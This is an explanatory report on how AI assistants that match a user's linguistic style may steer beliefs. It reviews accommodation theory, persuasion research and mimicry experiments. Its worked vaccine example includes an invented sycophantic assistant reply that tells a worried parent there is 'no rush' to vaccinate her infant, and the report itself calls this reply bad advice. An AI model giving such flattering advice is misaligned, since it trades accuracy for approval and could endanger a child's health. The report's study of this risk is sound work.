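# When matching a user's linguistic style turns into steering their beliefs

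## Matching a person's way of speaking, and changing what they believe

Linguistic accommodation means adjusting how you speak or write to suit the person you are addressing. A doctor describes a disease to a patient in plain words, and a teenager drops slang when talking to a grandparent. AI assistants, the chat programs built on large language models, also adjust to their users. Most of this is harmless, and much of it is useful because it helps people understand the answers. But a way of talking can also make a claim easier to accept without making it any better supported, and an assistant that fits its style to each of many millions of users could shift a lot of beliefs that way. Experiments can partly settle whether assistants do this, but deciding where ordinary adjustment turns into something worse also depends on what counts as fair influence.

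### Accommodation between people

Social psychologists have studied this idea since the 1970s, when Howard Giles and colleagues proposed speech accommodation theory. According to Gallois, Ogay and Giles's *Communication Accommodation Theory* (2005), they developed it because they thought the sociolinguistics of the time described how speech varied between settings better than it explained why. They renamed it communication accommodation theory in 1987, after extending it to nonverbal behaviour.

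Convergence means becoming more like the other person, for instance by taking on some of their accent, pace or wording. Divergence means emphasizing the differences, and maintenance means carrying on as before, whatever the other person does. Research on chatbots has kept these terms. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026), a study of existing conversations between people and language models, treats convergence as a speaker's style growing more similar to the other party's over time.

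Divergence is the easiest of these to hear. Giles, Coupland and Coupland's 1991 chapter *Communication, context, and consequence* describes an experiment with people learning Welsh in a language laboratory. A man with a very English accent asked them survey questions in their booths, and at one point challenged them for studying a "dying language with a dismal future". The learners answered in broader Welsh accents than before. Some used Welsh words, and one woman, after a silence, gently conjugated a rude verb into the microphone. The chapter also describes how some French Canadian shoppers in 1970s Montreal would ask an English-speaking salesperson, in fluent English, for a French-speaking one. They converged on the salesperson's language while distancing themselves through what they said. An AI assistant can just as freely match a user's style while keeping its distance from what the user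 says.

Gallois and colleagues give two main motives for convergence: speakers want to be liked, and they want to be understood. People tend to warm to those who resemble them, and familiar speech is easier to follow. Both motives usually favor convergence, but the theory predicts that a speaker who badly wants to fit in will accommodate even if comprehension suffers somewhat. Commercial interest can also produce convergence. Giles and colleagues cite a study of shops in Taiwan where sales staff converged toward customers more than customers converged toward them, and they concede that a practical goal explains some convergence better than a wish for approval does. A language model's replies can have the corresponding effects even if the model has none of these motives. A user may find a matched reply clearer, more likeable, or both, and may not be able to tell which.

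People also converge toward how they expect the other person to talk, which may not be how that person actually talks. In a 1982 study that Gallois and colleagues describe, speakers of lower status talked faster and made their accents more standard when paired with someone of higher status, while the higher-status partners slowed down and made theirs less standard. Both thought they were converging, but by outside measures they were moving apart, because each was aiming at a stereotype of the other's speech. Listeners' reactions also depend on the intentions they infer. They welcome convergence when they attribute it to friendliness, care less for it when they think the situation forced it, and dislike it when they suspect mockery.

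### Overaccommodation and elderspeak

*Communication Accommodation Theory* (Giles and Gardikiotis, 2025) defines overaccommodation as adjustment that the listener perceives as going past the level they want. Underaccommodation falls short of that level. A well-studied example of overaccommodation is elderspeak, the way many people talk to older people. *The two faces of elderspeak* (García, 2026) lists its features: slow delivery, high pitch and exaggerated intonation, short sentences, endearments, and "we" in place of "you". A carer helping someone to dress might say, "Okay sweetheart, we're going to put our sweater on now, aren't we?"

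Elderspeak is very common. In *Rejection of Care in Hospitalized Persons Living With Dementia*, Shaw, Ward and colleagues (2021) recorded 88 encounters between nursing staff and patients with dementia in one American hospital. Elderspeak took up 28.7% of the staff's speaking time and occurred in all but three encounters. Many older people find it patronizing, and García cites a finding that it doubles the likelihood of a person with dementia resisting care.

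Yet elderspeak's shorter, simpler sentences make instructions easier to follow, and some nursing-home residents with low functional abilities have found baby talk comforting, though more independent residents found it demeaning. Shaw, Gordon and Williams (2020), in *Understanding Elderspeak*, reviewed 83 articles and found the research divided on whether elderspeak aids comprehension at all, in part because studies define it differently. García proposes that listeners interpret the features together, so simple syntax comes across as help with the task when the voice is neutral but as a judgment of their mental ability when it is sing-song.

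Tag questions, a feature of elderspeak, can influence decisions. *Words and Language Matter*, a paper on language in the care of older people, gives an example about resuscitation: "You don't want CPR? Do you?" The wording strongly favours one answer without giving a reason for it.

A text-based assistant can't exaggerate its pitch, but it can use endearments, "we" and tag questions. Its designers also can't count on users to object. Giles and Gardikiotis report an experiment in which people judged robots that overaccommodated more favourably than robots that underaccommodated, perhaps because the excess looked like effort.

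### Five levels of adaptation

Accommodation researchers already separate sounding alike from other adjustments. Gallois and colleagues put convergence under one heading and, under others, simplifying for a listener's competence, choosing familiar topics, and offering reassurance. An assistant supplies the whole answer along with its tone, so a longer ladder is useful. The one used here has five levels:

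1. register and dialect, the variety of language a reply uses;
2. vocabulary;
3. examples from the user's own life;
4. framing, or which considerations, values and comparisons the reply puts first;
5. stance, the position the reply takes on the question.

The ordering is this report's own and runs from adjustments that can leave every claim in a reply unchanged to one that replaces the answer.

Suppose a parent types, hurriedly and in lower case, that her two-month-old has shots next week and the list is really long. She asks whether the whole vaccine schedule is just too much for a baby that small. Earlier in the conversation, she mentioned a son in preschool and said she tries to keep things natural at home. The replies below are invented. The first is not adapted to her, and each later reply adds one more kind of adaptation.

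| Level | Reply |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | Studies of the recommended schedule have not found that the number of vaccines harms infants. Postponing doses leaves an infant unprotected for longer. Fever and injection-site soreness are common; serious adverse reactions are rare. |
| 1. Register | So, studies of the schedule haven't found that the number of vaccines harms infants. Put doses off and she's just unprotected for longer. Fever and injection-site soreness are pretty common, serious adverse reactions are rare. |
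| 2. Vocabulary | So, studies of the schedule haven't found that getting this many shots hurts babies. Put some off and she just goes longer without protection. A fever or a sore leg is pretty common, really bad reactions are rare. |
| 3. Examples | Think of your son's preschool. He carries new germs home all the time, and her body is already dealing with those. Studies haven't found that this many shots hurts babies, and if you put some off she goes longer without protection. A fever or a sore leg is pretty common, really bad reactions are rare. |
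| 4. Framing | Shots get her body to build its own defences, much as it would after an infection, without her having to get sick first. Studies haven't found that this many hurts babies, and starting on time means she has those defences sooner. |
| 5. Stance | You know your baby, and it really is a lot for someone that little. Spreading the shots out over more visits is a gentler way to do it, and there's no rush. |

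The first three replies contain the same claims. A reply's dialect can also change without changing its claims. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) gave language models a request in African American English about a sister "who keep dragging me to the movies". They compared pairs of replies that differed only in dialect features, such as "who keep dragging you" and "who keeps dragging you". By default, chat models answer mostly in Standard English whatever the user's dialect, though they adopt British spelling more readily than African American English. More matching is not always better, because imitating a dialect can become stereotyping. Kou and colleagues leave it to speakers of a dialect to decide whether an assistant should reply in it.

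Even at the low levels, matching can change what a reply claims. Casual English tends to leave out hedges, and a reply that opened "nah, totally fine" would make a stronger claim than "studies haven't found". Borrowed vocabulary can also bring assumptions with it. If the parent had written about the "toxin load", a reply assuring her that the toxin load is small would have granted that there is one. Kou and colleagues use "accommodation" in Giles's sense and exclude the sense in which a hearer goes along with what a speaker presupposes, but a single word in an assistant's reply can do both.

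At the third level, the content begins to change. The preschool comparison is a fair reason, but the plain reply did not give it. The choice of example also determines which way the reply moves her beliefs. If she had mentioned a nephew who had a seizure with a fever after his shots, a reply built around him would have been just as personal and could have been just as accurate, but it would probably have left her more worried.

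The framed reply contains nothing false either. It opens with the body's own defences because she said she likes things natural. For a parent who had talked about looking out for others, it might have opened with newborns too young for their own shots. Both parents would get the same advice but come away with different ideas of the reasons for it. The reply also leaves out the fever and the sore leg because they did not suit the frame. This level is hard to police because checking the reply sentence by sentence would turn up no errors.

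The last reply sounds as warm as the others, but its answer is different, and it is bad advice because it denies the risk of waiting. The answer changed only because the parent was worried. A baby who has an immune disorder, or who had a severe allergic reaction to an earlier dose, may need different advice because the medical facts are different.

### What a style score measures

Researchers can put a number on part of the first level. Language style matching, or LSM, compares how often two people use function words, the pronouns, articles, prepositions and the like that hold sentences together whatever the topic. In the University of Texas at Austin's *What Mimicking One's Language Style May Mean About the Relationship* (2010), the psychologist James Pennebaker remarks that two people usually begin talking alike within seconds. For one category of words, where p1 and p2 are the percentages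 of each person's words that fall in it, the score is:

LSM = 1 − |p1 − p2| / (p1 + p2)

If personal pronouns make up 12% of the parent's words and 8% of the assistant's, the gap is 4, the sum is 20, and the score is 1 − 4/20 = 0.80. The full LSM score, which runs from 0 to 1, averages the scores for nine categories: personal pronouns, impersonal pronouns, articles, conjunctions, prepositions, auxiliary verbs, common adverbs, negations and quantifiers. In practice, researchers add a tiny constant to the denominator so that the formula still works when neither person uses a category. Dividing by the sum makes a given gap count for more in a rare category. For example, negations at 3% and 1% are two points apart and score 0.50.

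LSM is a reasonable measure of whether styles match, but it doesn't measure meaning, argument or truth. "The schedule is safe for her" and "The schedule is risky for her" contain the same function words, so an assistant could swap one for the other and reverse its advice to the parent without changing the score. The score also doesn't show who adjusted to whom, or whether anyone did, since two people who have always written alike will score high.

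### Where matching might become steering

Persuasion, steering, manipulation and sycophancy are distinct. Persuasion is an attempt to change someone's mind by giving them something to weigh, whether or not the argument is good. Steering is the movement of a user's belief in a particular direction, whether or not anyone intends it. Sound arguments also steer by this definition, so the cases that matter are those where the reasons given don't explain the change in belief. Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgement, though philosophers disagree about what that requires. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. The last reply to the parent, which tells her there's no rush, is sycophantic, and it may also steer her by turning a worry into a decision. The framed reply, about the body's own defences, could persuade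 her without being sycophantic.

The level at which matching becomes steering depends a lot on whether people find a reply more credible merely because it sounds like them. If they do, steering can start at the first level, where every claim stays the same, and an auditor who compared only the claims would miss it. If they don't, steering starts around the third level, where the reasons begin to vary with the reader.

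Whether the user chose the adaptation may also matter. Giles and Gardikiotis distinguish customization, in which users choose how a system adapts to them, from personalization, in which the system adapts without their knowledge. A parent who asks for plain words has chosen the second level herself, but she did not ask for an argument built on a passing remark about keeping things natural, and she cannot easily tell that she got one.

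## Why sounding alike might change a mind: the theories

Suppose the parent in the vaccine example reads the plain reply, while a similar parent reads the same claims in a reply that matches her own casual wording. Psychologists and rhetoricians have described several processes that would make the matched reply more believable, and a couple that would make it less so. These theories all predate today's chatbots, so applying them to an assistant takes some extrapolation.

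### Liking and identification

In the simplest account, which adds one step to accommodation theory's point about similarity, a matched reply makes the user like the assistant more, and people tend to agree with those they like.

The critic Kenneth Burke took the idea much further in *A Rhetoric of Motives* (1950), where he replaced persuasion, the traditional central concept of rhetoric, with identification. On this view, you persuade people by talking their language and making your ways look like theirs. Burke counted attitudes and ideas among the means of doing so, along with tone and gesture. Identification therefore covers everything from register to stance, with no clear line between sounding like an audience and siding with it.

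Between people, it makes some sense to be swayed by similar speech. Someone who talks like the parent may well have grown up somewhere similar and had similar worries, which makes their advice a little more relevant to her. An assistant's casual English is no evidence of a shared background, because the same assistant will write quite differently for the next user.

This theory predicts that matching will help false claims as much as true ones, because nothing in the chain depends on the argument. It also predicts that belief will move less than liking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that matching raises liking by 0.3 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's ratings vary), and that each standard deviation of liking raises agreement by 0.2. If liking is the only route, agreement rises by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting these effects, an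 experimenter would need about 175 people per group for liking and about 4,400 per group for agreement. A small study in which users liked the matched assistant more but did not believe it more would therefore be weak evidence against the theory.

### Ease taken for truth

Familiar material is easier to process than new material. Schwarz (2023) points out that this makes ease a useful cue when people judge whether they have seen something before, or how popular an opinion is. But clear print or simple wording can also make material feel easy, and people often can't tell where the feeling comes from. *Processing of veracity cues* (2025) describes an experiment in which Reber and Schwarz showed people true and false statements in black or yellow ink on a white background. People judged the hard-to-read yellow statements true at about the rate of chance, and the black ones true more often than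 that, whether or not they were true.

*Judging Truth* (Brashier and Marsh, 2020) treats such feelings as one of three things people use to decide what to believe. People also tend to accept claims because most of the claims they meet are true, and they sometimes check a claim against what they remember. A review by Schwarz (2023) includes trust and risk among the judgements that ease affects, and a parent asking about vaccines has to judge both.

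If belief follows ease, an assistant's matching should steer users even at the lowest levels of the ladder. But matching doesn't always make a reply easier to read. A lawyer who writes sixty-word sentences would get long sentences back, and a hurried typist might get a reply with no punctuation. The ease theory predicts that these users will believe a plain reply more than a matched one, unless long practice has made their own style easier for them, while the similarity theory predicts the opposite. Studying such users could help experimenters tell the two theories apart.

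Schwarz, Newman and Leach (2016), in *Making the truth stick & the myths fade*, warn that people who try to debunk a myth often make it easier to accept by repeating it or illustrating it with anecdotes and pictures. They recommend making the true information as easy to process as possible. By the same reasoning, an assistant that politely restates the parent's worry in her own words before correcting it could strengthen the worry. Using her everyday words for the correction could make the correction easier to accept.

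Ease of processing is a limited cue to truth. Repeating a statement increases its perceived truth more than printing it clearly does, so a slight change of register may have little effect. In the first experiment of *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, participants judged truth entirely by whether a statement came from an expert, a layperson or an unknown source. Adding pictures, which should have made the statements easier to process, had no effect. If a user already regards an assistant as an expert, making its statements easier to process may do little to make them more believable.

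### Shared words and a shared picture

Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod developed the interactive alignment model to explain how people converse so easily. Their account in *Why is conversation so easy?* (Garrod and Pickering, 2004) is roughly that hearing a word or grammatical structure activates it in the listener's mind. Because people use the same mental representations for listening and speaking, the listener becomes more likely to use that word or structure next, usually without noticing. Copying at one level then encourages copying at others. For example, people are more likely to say "the sheep that is red" after hearing "the goat that is red" than after "the door that is red", because sheep and goats are related in meaning. Eventually the two speakers share a situation model, a mental picture of who and what they are talking about and how these relate.

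The evidence for copying is good. A researcher examined 3,003 cases in a corpus of spoken British English where a speaker chose between forms like "give the boy a book" and "give a book to the boy". The two forms were about equally common, yet in 63% of cases the speaker used the same form as in the previous example.

People can share a picture of what they are discussing and still hold different opinions about it. Pickering and Garrod (2004), in *Toward a mechanistic psychology of dialogue*, give the example of two people arguing over the Conservative and Labour parties. The two speakers have to agree on what the names refer to, and roughly what each party stands for, before they can disagree about which is better.

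Some words, however, imply a judgement. *Alignment as the Basis for Successful Communication* (Pickering and Garrod, 2006) discusses an abortion trial in which the prosecuting lawyer tended to say "baby" or "unborn child" and the defendant "foetus". Both sides knew what the other meant, but if the defendant had said "baby", listeners would have taken it as an admission that this was a person with a right not to be killed. Pickering and Garrod suggest that the prosecutor's use of "baby" might have led the defendant to soften his position as well as change his vocabulary. People who use the same words would then be more likely to hold similar views. Pickering and Garrod leave open whether such effects occur and how strong they are, so the step from shared words to shared views, which matters most for steering, is a conjecture.

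If the conjecture is right, the effect depends on who adopts whose words. In Pickering and Garrod's account, speakers assume by default that the other party shares their understanding of the situation, and keeping track of exceptions takes effort. When an assistant repeats the parent's phrase "toxin load", she may therefore hear agreement where it has only copied her words, and become surer of what she already thought. She is more likely to form a new belief when she picks up one of the assistant's terms. "A gentler schedule" and "leaving her unprotected" can describe the same delay in vaccination, and whichever phrase the parent starts using will affect how she thinks about it. Since copying at one level of language encourages copying at others, she might adopt the assistant's phrase more readily if the rest of the reply already sounds like her, though the theory doesn't guarantee this.

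People catch many misunderstandings in conversation by asking. If someone mentions Robert's sister and the listener is thinking of a Robert who has no sister, the listener asks "Sister?" and they work out which Robert is meant. A chat user can do this too, but only if something strikes her as odd. *Just how aligned are interlocutors' representations?*, a reply to Pickering and Garrod, uses experiments on survey questions to argue that people may be less aligned than they appear, even when they believe they have understood each other. The parent could finish a friendly exchange about what is "natural" without discovering that she and the assistant were using the word differently.

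### A shortcut, or a reason to think harder

Matching could also make people more critical. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) use "elaboration" to mean how carefully a person thinks about the arguments on an issue. Someone who hears a proposal for tax reform might go to the library and recalculate their own taxes under the new rules, or might just trust the Treasury Secretary. Petty and Cacioppo call persuasion through careful thought the central route, and persuasion through a simple cue, such as an attractive or expert source, the peripheral route. People take the central route when they are both motivated and able to think the issue through.

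The same feature of a message can influence a reader in several ways. Suppose a parent asks an assistant for advice and it replies in her style. The matched style might serve as a cue, so she accepts the advice because the assistant sounds like her kind of person. It might make her feel that the reply is addressed to her, so she reads it more closely. It might also bias her thinking, so she looks mainly for reasons to agree. Occasionally the style is itself an argument. If she wants help writing a toast in her family's dialect, a reply in that dialect is good evidence that the assistant can do the job.

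Researchers can distinguish the shortcut from closer reading by varying the quality of the arguments. The invented numbers below show how far a reply might move readers toward its conclusion on a 100-point scale.

| Reply | Strong argument | Weak argument |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unmatched | 10 | 4 |
| Matched, style works as a shortcut | 13 | 7 |
| Matched, style prompts closer reading | 14 | 1 |

An experimenter who used only strong arguments would see a gain of 3 or 4 points but could not tell which process had produced it. Averaging over strong and weak arguments would be just as misleading. If matching made people read more closely, the average would rise only from 7 to 7.5, which looks like almost no effect, even though people had become much better at telling strong arguments from weak ones.

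These two processes deserve different moral judgements. When matching works as a shortcut, the parent's belief shifts for a reason that has nothing to do with vaccines, and it would have shifted just as readily toward a falsehood. If matching instead makes her read more closely, her belief depends more on her own judgement. Shortcuts can be reasonable, since nobody has time to examine every message, and trusting a real expert is often sensible. But an assistant can match a user's style equally easily for any claim, so the style is a poor guide to which claims are true.

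The parent cares a great deal about the answer, which favours careful thought. But high stakes alone won't protect her, because she may be unable to assess the immunology. Petty and Cacioppo predict that motivated people who can't evaluate a message may still fall back on simple cues. They also predict that beliefs based on cues fade sooner, give way more easily to counterarguments and guide behaviour less than beliefs based on careful thought. If matching works only as a cue, much of its effect might be gone after a few weeks, unless she keeps going back to the same assistant.

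Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* reports that Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis of 134 effects broadly supported the model's central prediction. Critics object that a theory in which one feature can play so many roles is hard to prove wrong. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) proposed a rival theory with a single route to persuasion, in which cues and arguments are both evidence and differ mainly in how hard they are to process. "It talks like me, so it understands my situation" would then be a short argument with a doubtful premise. If they are right, the moral difference depends on whether that premise is true, and calling style a "cue" doesn't settle that.

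### When matching should fail

Most research on personalized matching, which fits a message to its recipient, has concluded that matching helps persuasion. But *A Review and Conceptual Framework for Understanding Personalized Matching Effects in Persuasion* (Teeny, Siev and colleagues, 2021) also describes cases where it backfired. One possible reason is that a match can make people more confident in whatever they are already thinking. If a user is thinking "that's a feeble argument", feeling at home with the assistant could make them more sure of it.

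Another reason comes from expectancy violations theory, which Judee Burgoon proposed in the 1970s to explain how people react when someone stands unexpectedly close or far away. Unexpected behaviour attracts attention. If people welcome the surprise, they respond better than they would have to expected behaviour, and if they don't, they respond worse. Their reaction depends heavily on who surprises them. A little informality from a hospital's assistant might come across as kind, while heavy slang from the same assistant might make a worried parent doubt its competence. Once users come to expect assistants to match their style, matching should stop being a pleasant surprise, and a stiff reply might become an unwelcome one.

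The persuasion knowledge model concerns what people know about how others try to influence them. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, argued that earlier theories had ignored this knowledge, which people use to cope with advertisers and salespeople. Their change-of-meaning principle holds that people respond differently to an action once they recognize it as a tactic. For example, a customer enjoys a car dealer's interest in her children until she realizes it is part of the sales pitch.

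Few users have had much practice at spotting a matched style. Each sees only the replies written to her, so she has nothing to compare them with. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, count people's assumptions about marketers' goals as part of persuasion knowledge. A user may assume that an assistant has nothing to sell and forget about the company that runs it.

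Asking people whether they intend to do something is a similar case, because it can change what they do without looking like persuasion. Teaching people about this effect weakens it, so a notice explaining that an assistant adapts to its user's style might also reduce the influence of matching. But recognizing a tactic doesn't always make people suspicious, and it can make them trust the persuader more if they think the tactic is credible. A parent who asked for plain language knows that the assistant is adapting and has no reason to mind.

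### Rival predictions

The table applies each theory to a matched reply. Some of the entries are inferences, since the theorists did not have assistants in mind.

| Theory | Does matching help weak arguments as much as strong ones? | Does noticing it remove the effect? | Can liking rise without belief moving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity and liking | Yes | Only if noticing spoils the liking | No, but the belief shift may be too small to detect |
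| Processing fluency | Yes | Yes, if users trace the ease to the wording | Yes, if the matched reply is no easier to read |
| Interactive alignment | It depends on the words, more than on the argument | Partly; users can resist a term with effort | Yes; understanding is not agreement |
| Elaboration likelihood: style as shortcut | Yes | Probably, if noticing makes users think harder | Yes, among users who are already thinking hard |
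| Elaboration likelihood: style prompts closer reading | No; strong arguments gain and weak ones lose | Not necessarily | Yes, if the arguments are weak |
| Expectancy violation | No clear prediction | No; a welcome surprise can still help | Yes, if users enjoy the style but doubt the competence |
| Persuasion knowledge | No clear prediction | Often, and it may reverse the effect | Yes, if users enjoy the manner but discount the advice |

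Theory can't settle these disagreements, partly because none of the theories predicts the size of its effect and several processes can operate at once. A matched reply might make the parent like the assistant more while also helping her see that its argument is weak. If the two effects cancelled out, her belief wouldn't change, and supporters of almost any theory in the table could explain why.

The theories can also be made to fit many different results after the fact. Petty and Cacioppo's model can fit a gain, a loss or no change, depending on how hard the user was thinking, and expectancy violations theory can fit either direction, depending on whether she welcomed the surprise. To test them, researchers have to measure the thinking or the surprise separately from the belief. They also have to find out whether people respond to a machine's matching as they would to a person's. An assistant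 can sound like a lawyer to one user and a teenager to another within the same minute, while a friend who sounds like the parent usually sounds that way to everyone.

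## Tests of matching between people

Psychologists have tested what people gain by copying another person's words and movements. Most of these experiments measured tips, points or liking, and only a few measured whether anyone changed their mind. Framing researchers have measured attitudes hundreds of times, but the messages they compared differed in argument as well as style.

### Copying someone's words

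In the best-known experiment, described in *Mimicry for money*, Rick van Baaren and colleagues (2003) had a waitress at an American-style restaurant in the southern Netherlands repeat the order word for word to half her customers. To the rest she said something else positive, such as "Coming right up!" The customers whose orders she repeated tipped nearly three guilders (about $1.20) on average, almost double what the others left, according to Loose Wire Blog's *Copy the customer, get a bigger tip* (2003), which relays a report in Nature. In a second experiment, the researchers also recorded ordinary tips beforehand, and repeating orders raised tips above that baseline too. The gap therefore can't be entirely due to customers tipping less when the waitress didn't repeat their order.

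Hearing an order repeated also reassures customers that they will get the right food, and some might tip for that. In a follow-up, van Baaren had servers make it clear to every customer that they had taken the order, in some cases by paraphrasing it or writing it down at the table. Word-for-word repetition still brought larger tips. *Does it pay to imitate?* (Lelonkiewicz, Pickering and Branigan, 2021) raises a different objection to the original experiment. The waitresses had instructions to behave consistently, but the original paper reported no check that they did, and a waitress who spoke fewer words to the customers she wasn't copying may have seemed curt.

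Later field experiments had similar results. *The chameleon effect in customer relationship management* describes one by Kulesza and colleagues in which a waitress earned more in tips when she copied a customer even once, at either the beginning or the end of the visit. The editorial *Interpersonal skills* summarizes two more, with 46 and 120 people, in which customers were more satisfied with staff who copied their speech, and also thought better of the product and the whole organization. This change in opinion is more relevant to steering than the tips are, because a clerk's choice of words is no evidence of a product's quality.

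Online negotiation is closer to a conversation with a chatbot, since each side sees only text. In *Early words that work*, Swaab, Maddux and Sinaceur (2011) paired 66 business students in Thailand as recruiters and job candidates. Each pair had an hour to settle eight issues, which were worth different numbers of points to the two sides. They told some recruiters to copy the candidate's emoticons, jargon and abbreviations during the first ten minutes, and others to do so during the last ten. The control group got no such instruction. Early copiers averaged 6,182 points, late copiers 4,345 and the control group 4,691.

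Each group had only 11 pairs, and the difference between early copiers and the control group narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .056). The raw difference was about 0.8 standard deviations, which would be a remarkably large effect for copying a few emoticons. Estimates from samples this small often shrink in larger replications.

Swaab and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 48 Dutch and American executives. Recruiters who copied candidates early again outscored those who copied late, by 6,183 points to 4,758. This time there was no control group, so early copying may have helped, late copying may have hurt, or both. Candidates also scored higher when the recruiter copied them late, which hadn't happened in Thailand. The candidates' trust in the recruiter statistically accounted for the advantage of copying early. A candidate can trust a recruiter and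 concede points without coming to believe anything new, though trust could make a person easier to steer.

Other research on negotiation is less favorable to matching. In Discover's *Choose Your Words Wisely to Win a Negotiation*, the psychologist Molly Ireland suggests that high language style matching may go with a more comfortable conversation and still derail a negotiation. *The Cooperation Link* cites studies that linked verbal mimicry to more cooperation and another that linked it to less.

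Lelonkiewicz and colleagues, including Martin Pickering of the interactive alignment model, ran a more tightly controlled test of copying words. They preregistered two experiments, fixing their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. British participants and an online partner, which was really a computer program, took turns naming pictures and matching pictures to names. For some participants, the program reused their words, so a person who had typed "eraser" later saw "eraser". For the others, it used an alternative, such as "rubber". Participants then rated the partner and the interaction on nine-point scales and played a game in which they could put up to 40 credits a turn into a shared pool.

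| Average score | Partner used different words | Partner used the same words |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rating of partner, experiment 1 (155 people) | 5.57 | 5.60 |
| Rating of partner, experiment 2 (147 people) | 6.03 | 6.10 |
| Rating of interaction, experiment 1 | 6.27 | 6.15 |
| Rating of interaction, experiment 2 | 6.56 | 6.75 |
| Credits shared, experiment 1 | 25.48 | 25.94 |
| Credits shared, experiment 2 | 26.89 | 25.79 |

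None of these differences was statistically significant. The samples were large enough to detect an effect of half a standard deviation reliably, but they could have missed a smaller one. Lelonkiewicz and colleagues also suspect that naming pictures for an anonymous stranger didn't feel social. They had added an exchange of introductions to the second experiment for that reason, but it made no difference.

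Their review of earlier experiments on copied grammar is just as discouraging. In one experiment, people spent longer helping a partner who had copied their sentence structures, but only if they were native speakers of the language. An earlier study from the same laboratory found no such effect. Another team found that copying made people like the speaker less, but found no reliable effect in a second experiment with the same method.

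### Copying someone's movements

*Digital Chameleons* (Bailenson and Yee, 2005) tested whether mimicry makes a speaker more persuasive. Participants in virtual reality listened to a computer-controlled character present an argument. As it spoke, its head either repeated the listener's own movements four seconds late or replayed those of a previous participant. Listeners found the copying character more persuasive and rated its traits more positively, although they could not detect the copying. Copying someone's head movements gives them no reason to accept an argument, so this is a fairly pure case of matching acting as a persuasive cue. *The Psychologist*, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported the researchers' warning that people could use such mimicry to manipulate others, including in online chat rooms.

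A person trained to copy someone may also smile more or make more eye contact without meaning to, whereas a program can change one behaviour and leave the rest alone. In *Testing the relationship between mimicry, trust and rapport in virtual reality conversations*, Hale and Hamilton (2016) used this control to test whether copying by itself creates rapport. In their first experiment, 50 people took turns describing photographs with two virtual characters, one of which copied their head and torso movements. Average rapport was slightly higher with the copying character, at 0.69 against 0.63 on a sliding scale. Copying had no significant effect on trust, feelings of similarity or how smoothly the interaction went.

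They then preregistered a second experiment, in which 40 people each met four characters. This time copying had no significant effect on liking, rapport or trust, though the effect on trust was close to significant. Participants also had to navigate a virtual maze with advice from the characters, and they followed that advice about 63% of the time whether or not the character had copied them. Hale and Hamilton consider the second experiment more definitive and think the first result may have been a false positive.

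Earlier virtual experiments had given inconsistent results too. Hale and Hamilton describe one in which the same copying program raised liking and trust for one character but not for another. None of this directly refutes Bailenson and Yee's finding, because Hale and Hamilton's characters described photographs and didn't argue for anything. But if copying doesn't reliably make people like or trust a speaker, that weakens the most obvious explanation of why it would persuade them.

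These experiments can't show whether people stop responding to copying once they notice it, as the persuasion knowledge model would predict. In Hale and Hamilton's first experiment, 11 of 36 people noticed the character copying them when the delay was one second, compared with 1 of 26 when it was three seconds. The researchers excluded everyone who noticed, since those people might have guessed the experiment's purpose and rated the characters accordingly.

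### Who wins arguments on Reddit

In records of real arguments, by contrast, people care about the subject and sometimes change their minds, but no experimenter controls who writes what. *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) studied ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion with their reasons and invite others to argue against it. When a reply changes the poster's view, the poster awards it a delta symbol and explains how.

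Tan and colleagues paired each successful argument with the unsuccessful argument on the same post that was closest to it in vocabulary. They studied 3,456 of these pairs and tested their conclusions on another 807. In one pair, the poster believed people should be free to drive at whatever speed they found comfortable. One challenger asked who would decide what counted as reckless. The other, who won the delta, asked the poster to imagine one driver doing 35 and another wanting to do 65 in the same lane.

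The researchers then measured how far each argument's words overlapped with the original post's. One of their measures was Jaccard similarity:

J = |A ∩ O| / |A ∪ O|

Here A is the set of distinct words in the argument and O is the set in the original post, so J is the number of words they share divided by the number that appear in either. The researchers calculated J separately for content words and for stopwords, which are very common words such as "the" and "of" and correspond roughly to function words. Successful arguments overlapped more with the post in stopwords and less in content words. This could suggest, but doesn't establish, that people are more persuasive when they sound like the other person and tell them something new.

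But successful arguments were also longer, and length alone can raise the stopword score. In an invented example, a post uses 60 different stopwords. A short reply uses 40, of which 30 are also in the post, so J = 30/70, or 0.43. A longer reply by the same writer uses 80 and shares 50, so J = 50/90, or 0.56. The language has a limited number of stopwords and a longer reply uses more of them, so its score rises even if the writer isn't adapting to anyone.

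When Tan and colleagues cut the longer reply in each pair to the length of the shorter one, the successful arguments were less similar to the post on every measure, including stopwords. Cutting a reply discards part of the argument, so this doesn't prove that differences in length caused the original stopword result. Still, a finding that reverses under such a basic check is poor evidence that matching style persuades people. Successful arguments shared fewer content words with the post whether or not the replies were cut. This low overlap was among the best signs of a successful argument, probably because new words often bring new information or a new perspective.

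Even a stronger link between style and success would not show that people were persuaded by the style, and Tan and colleagues disclaim any causal explanation. A challenger who reads a post closely may pick up its phrasing and also answer the worry behind it, in which case the answer, not the phrasing, would have persuaded the poster. Two people with similar educations may write alike and also find the same reasons convincing. In longer conversations, persuasion can also cause matching, because someone who is coming round to a view may start to talk like the person arguing for it. Some of Swaab and colleagues' data have a similar problem. Recruiters who copied more in the first ten minutes earned more points (r = .64), but a recruiter whose negotiation has started well may find it easier to echo the other side.

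Romero and colleagues (2015) found that US presidential candidates who matched their opponent's function words more closely in debates tended to gain in the polls afterwards. But a candidate who is on form might engage more directly with an opponent's points and impress voters for that reason, not because of the matching. Even a proven effect on voters would differ from the effect of a chatbot matching the person it is trying to inform, because the candidates matched each other while the voters only watched.

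### Matching the reasons

Moral reframing works at the fourth level of the ladder. People who use it argue for a position from their audience's moral values instead of their own. An environmentalist speaking to conservatives, for example, might talk about keeping the nation's rivers pure. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer did much of the early research on its effects.

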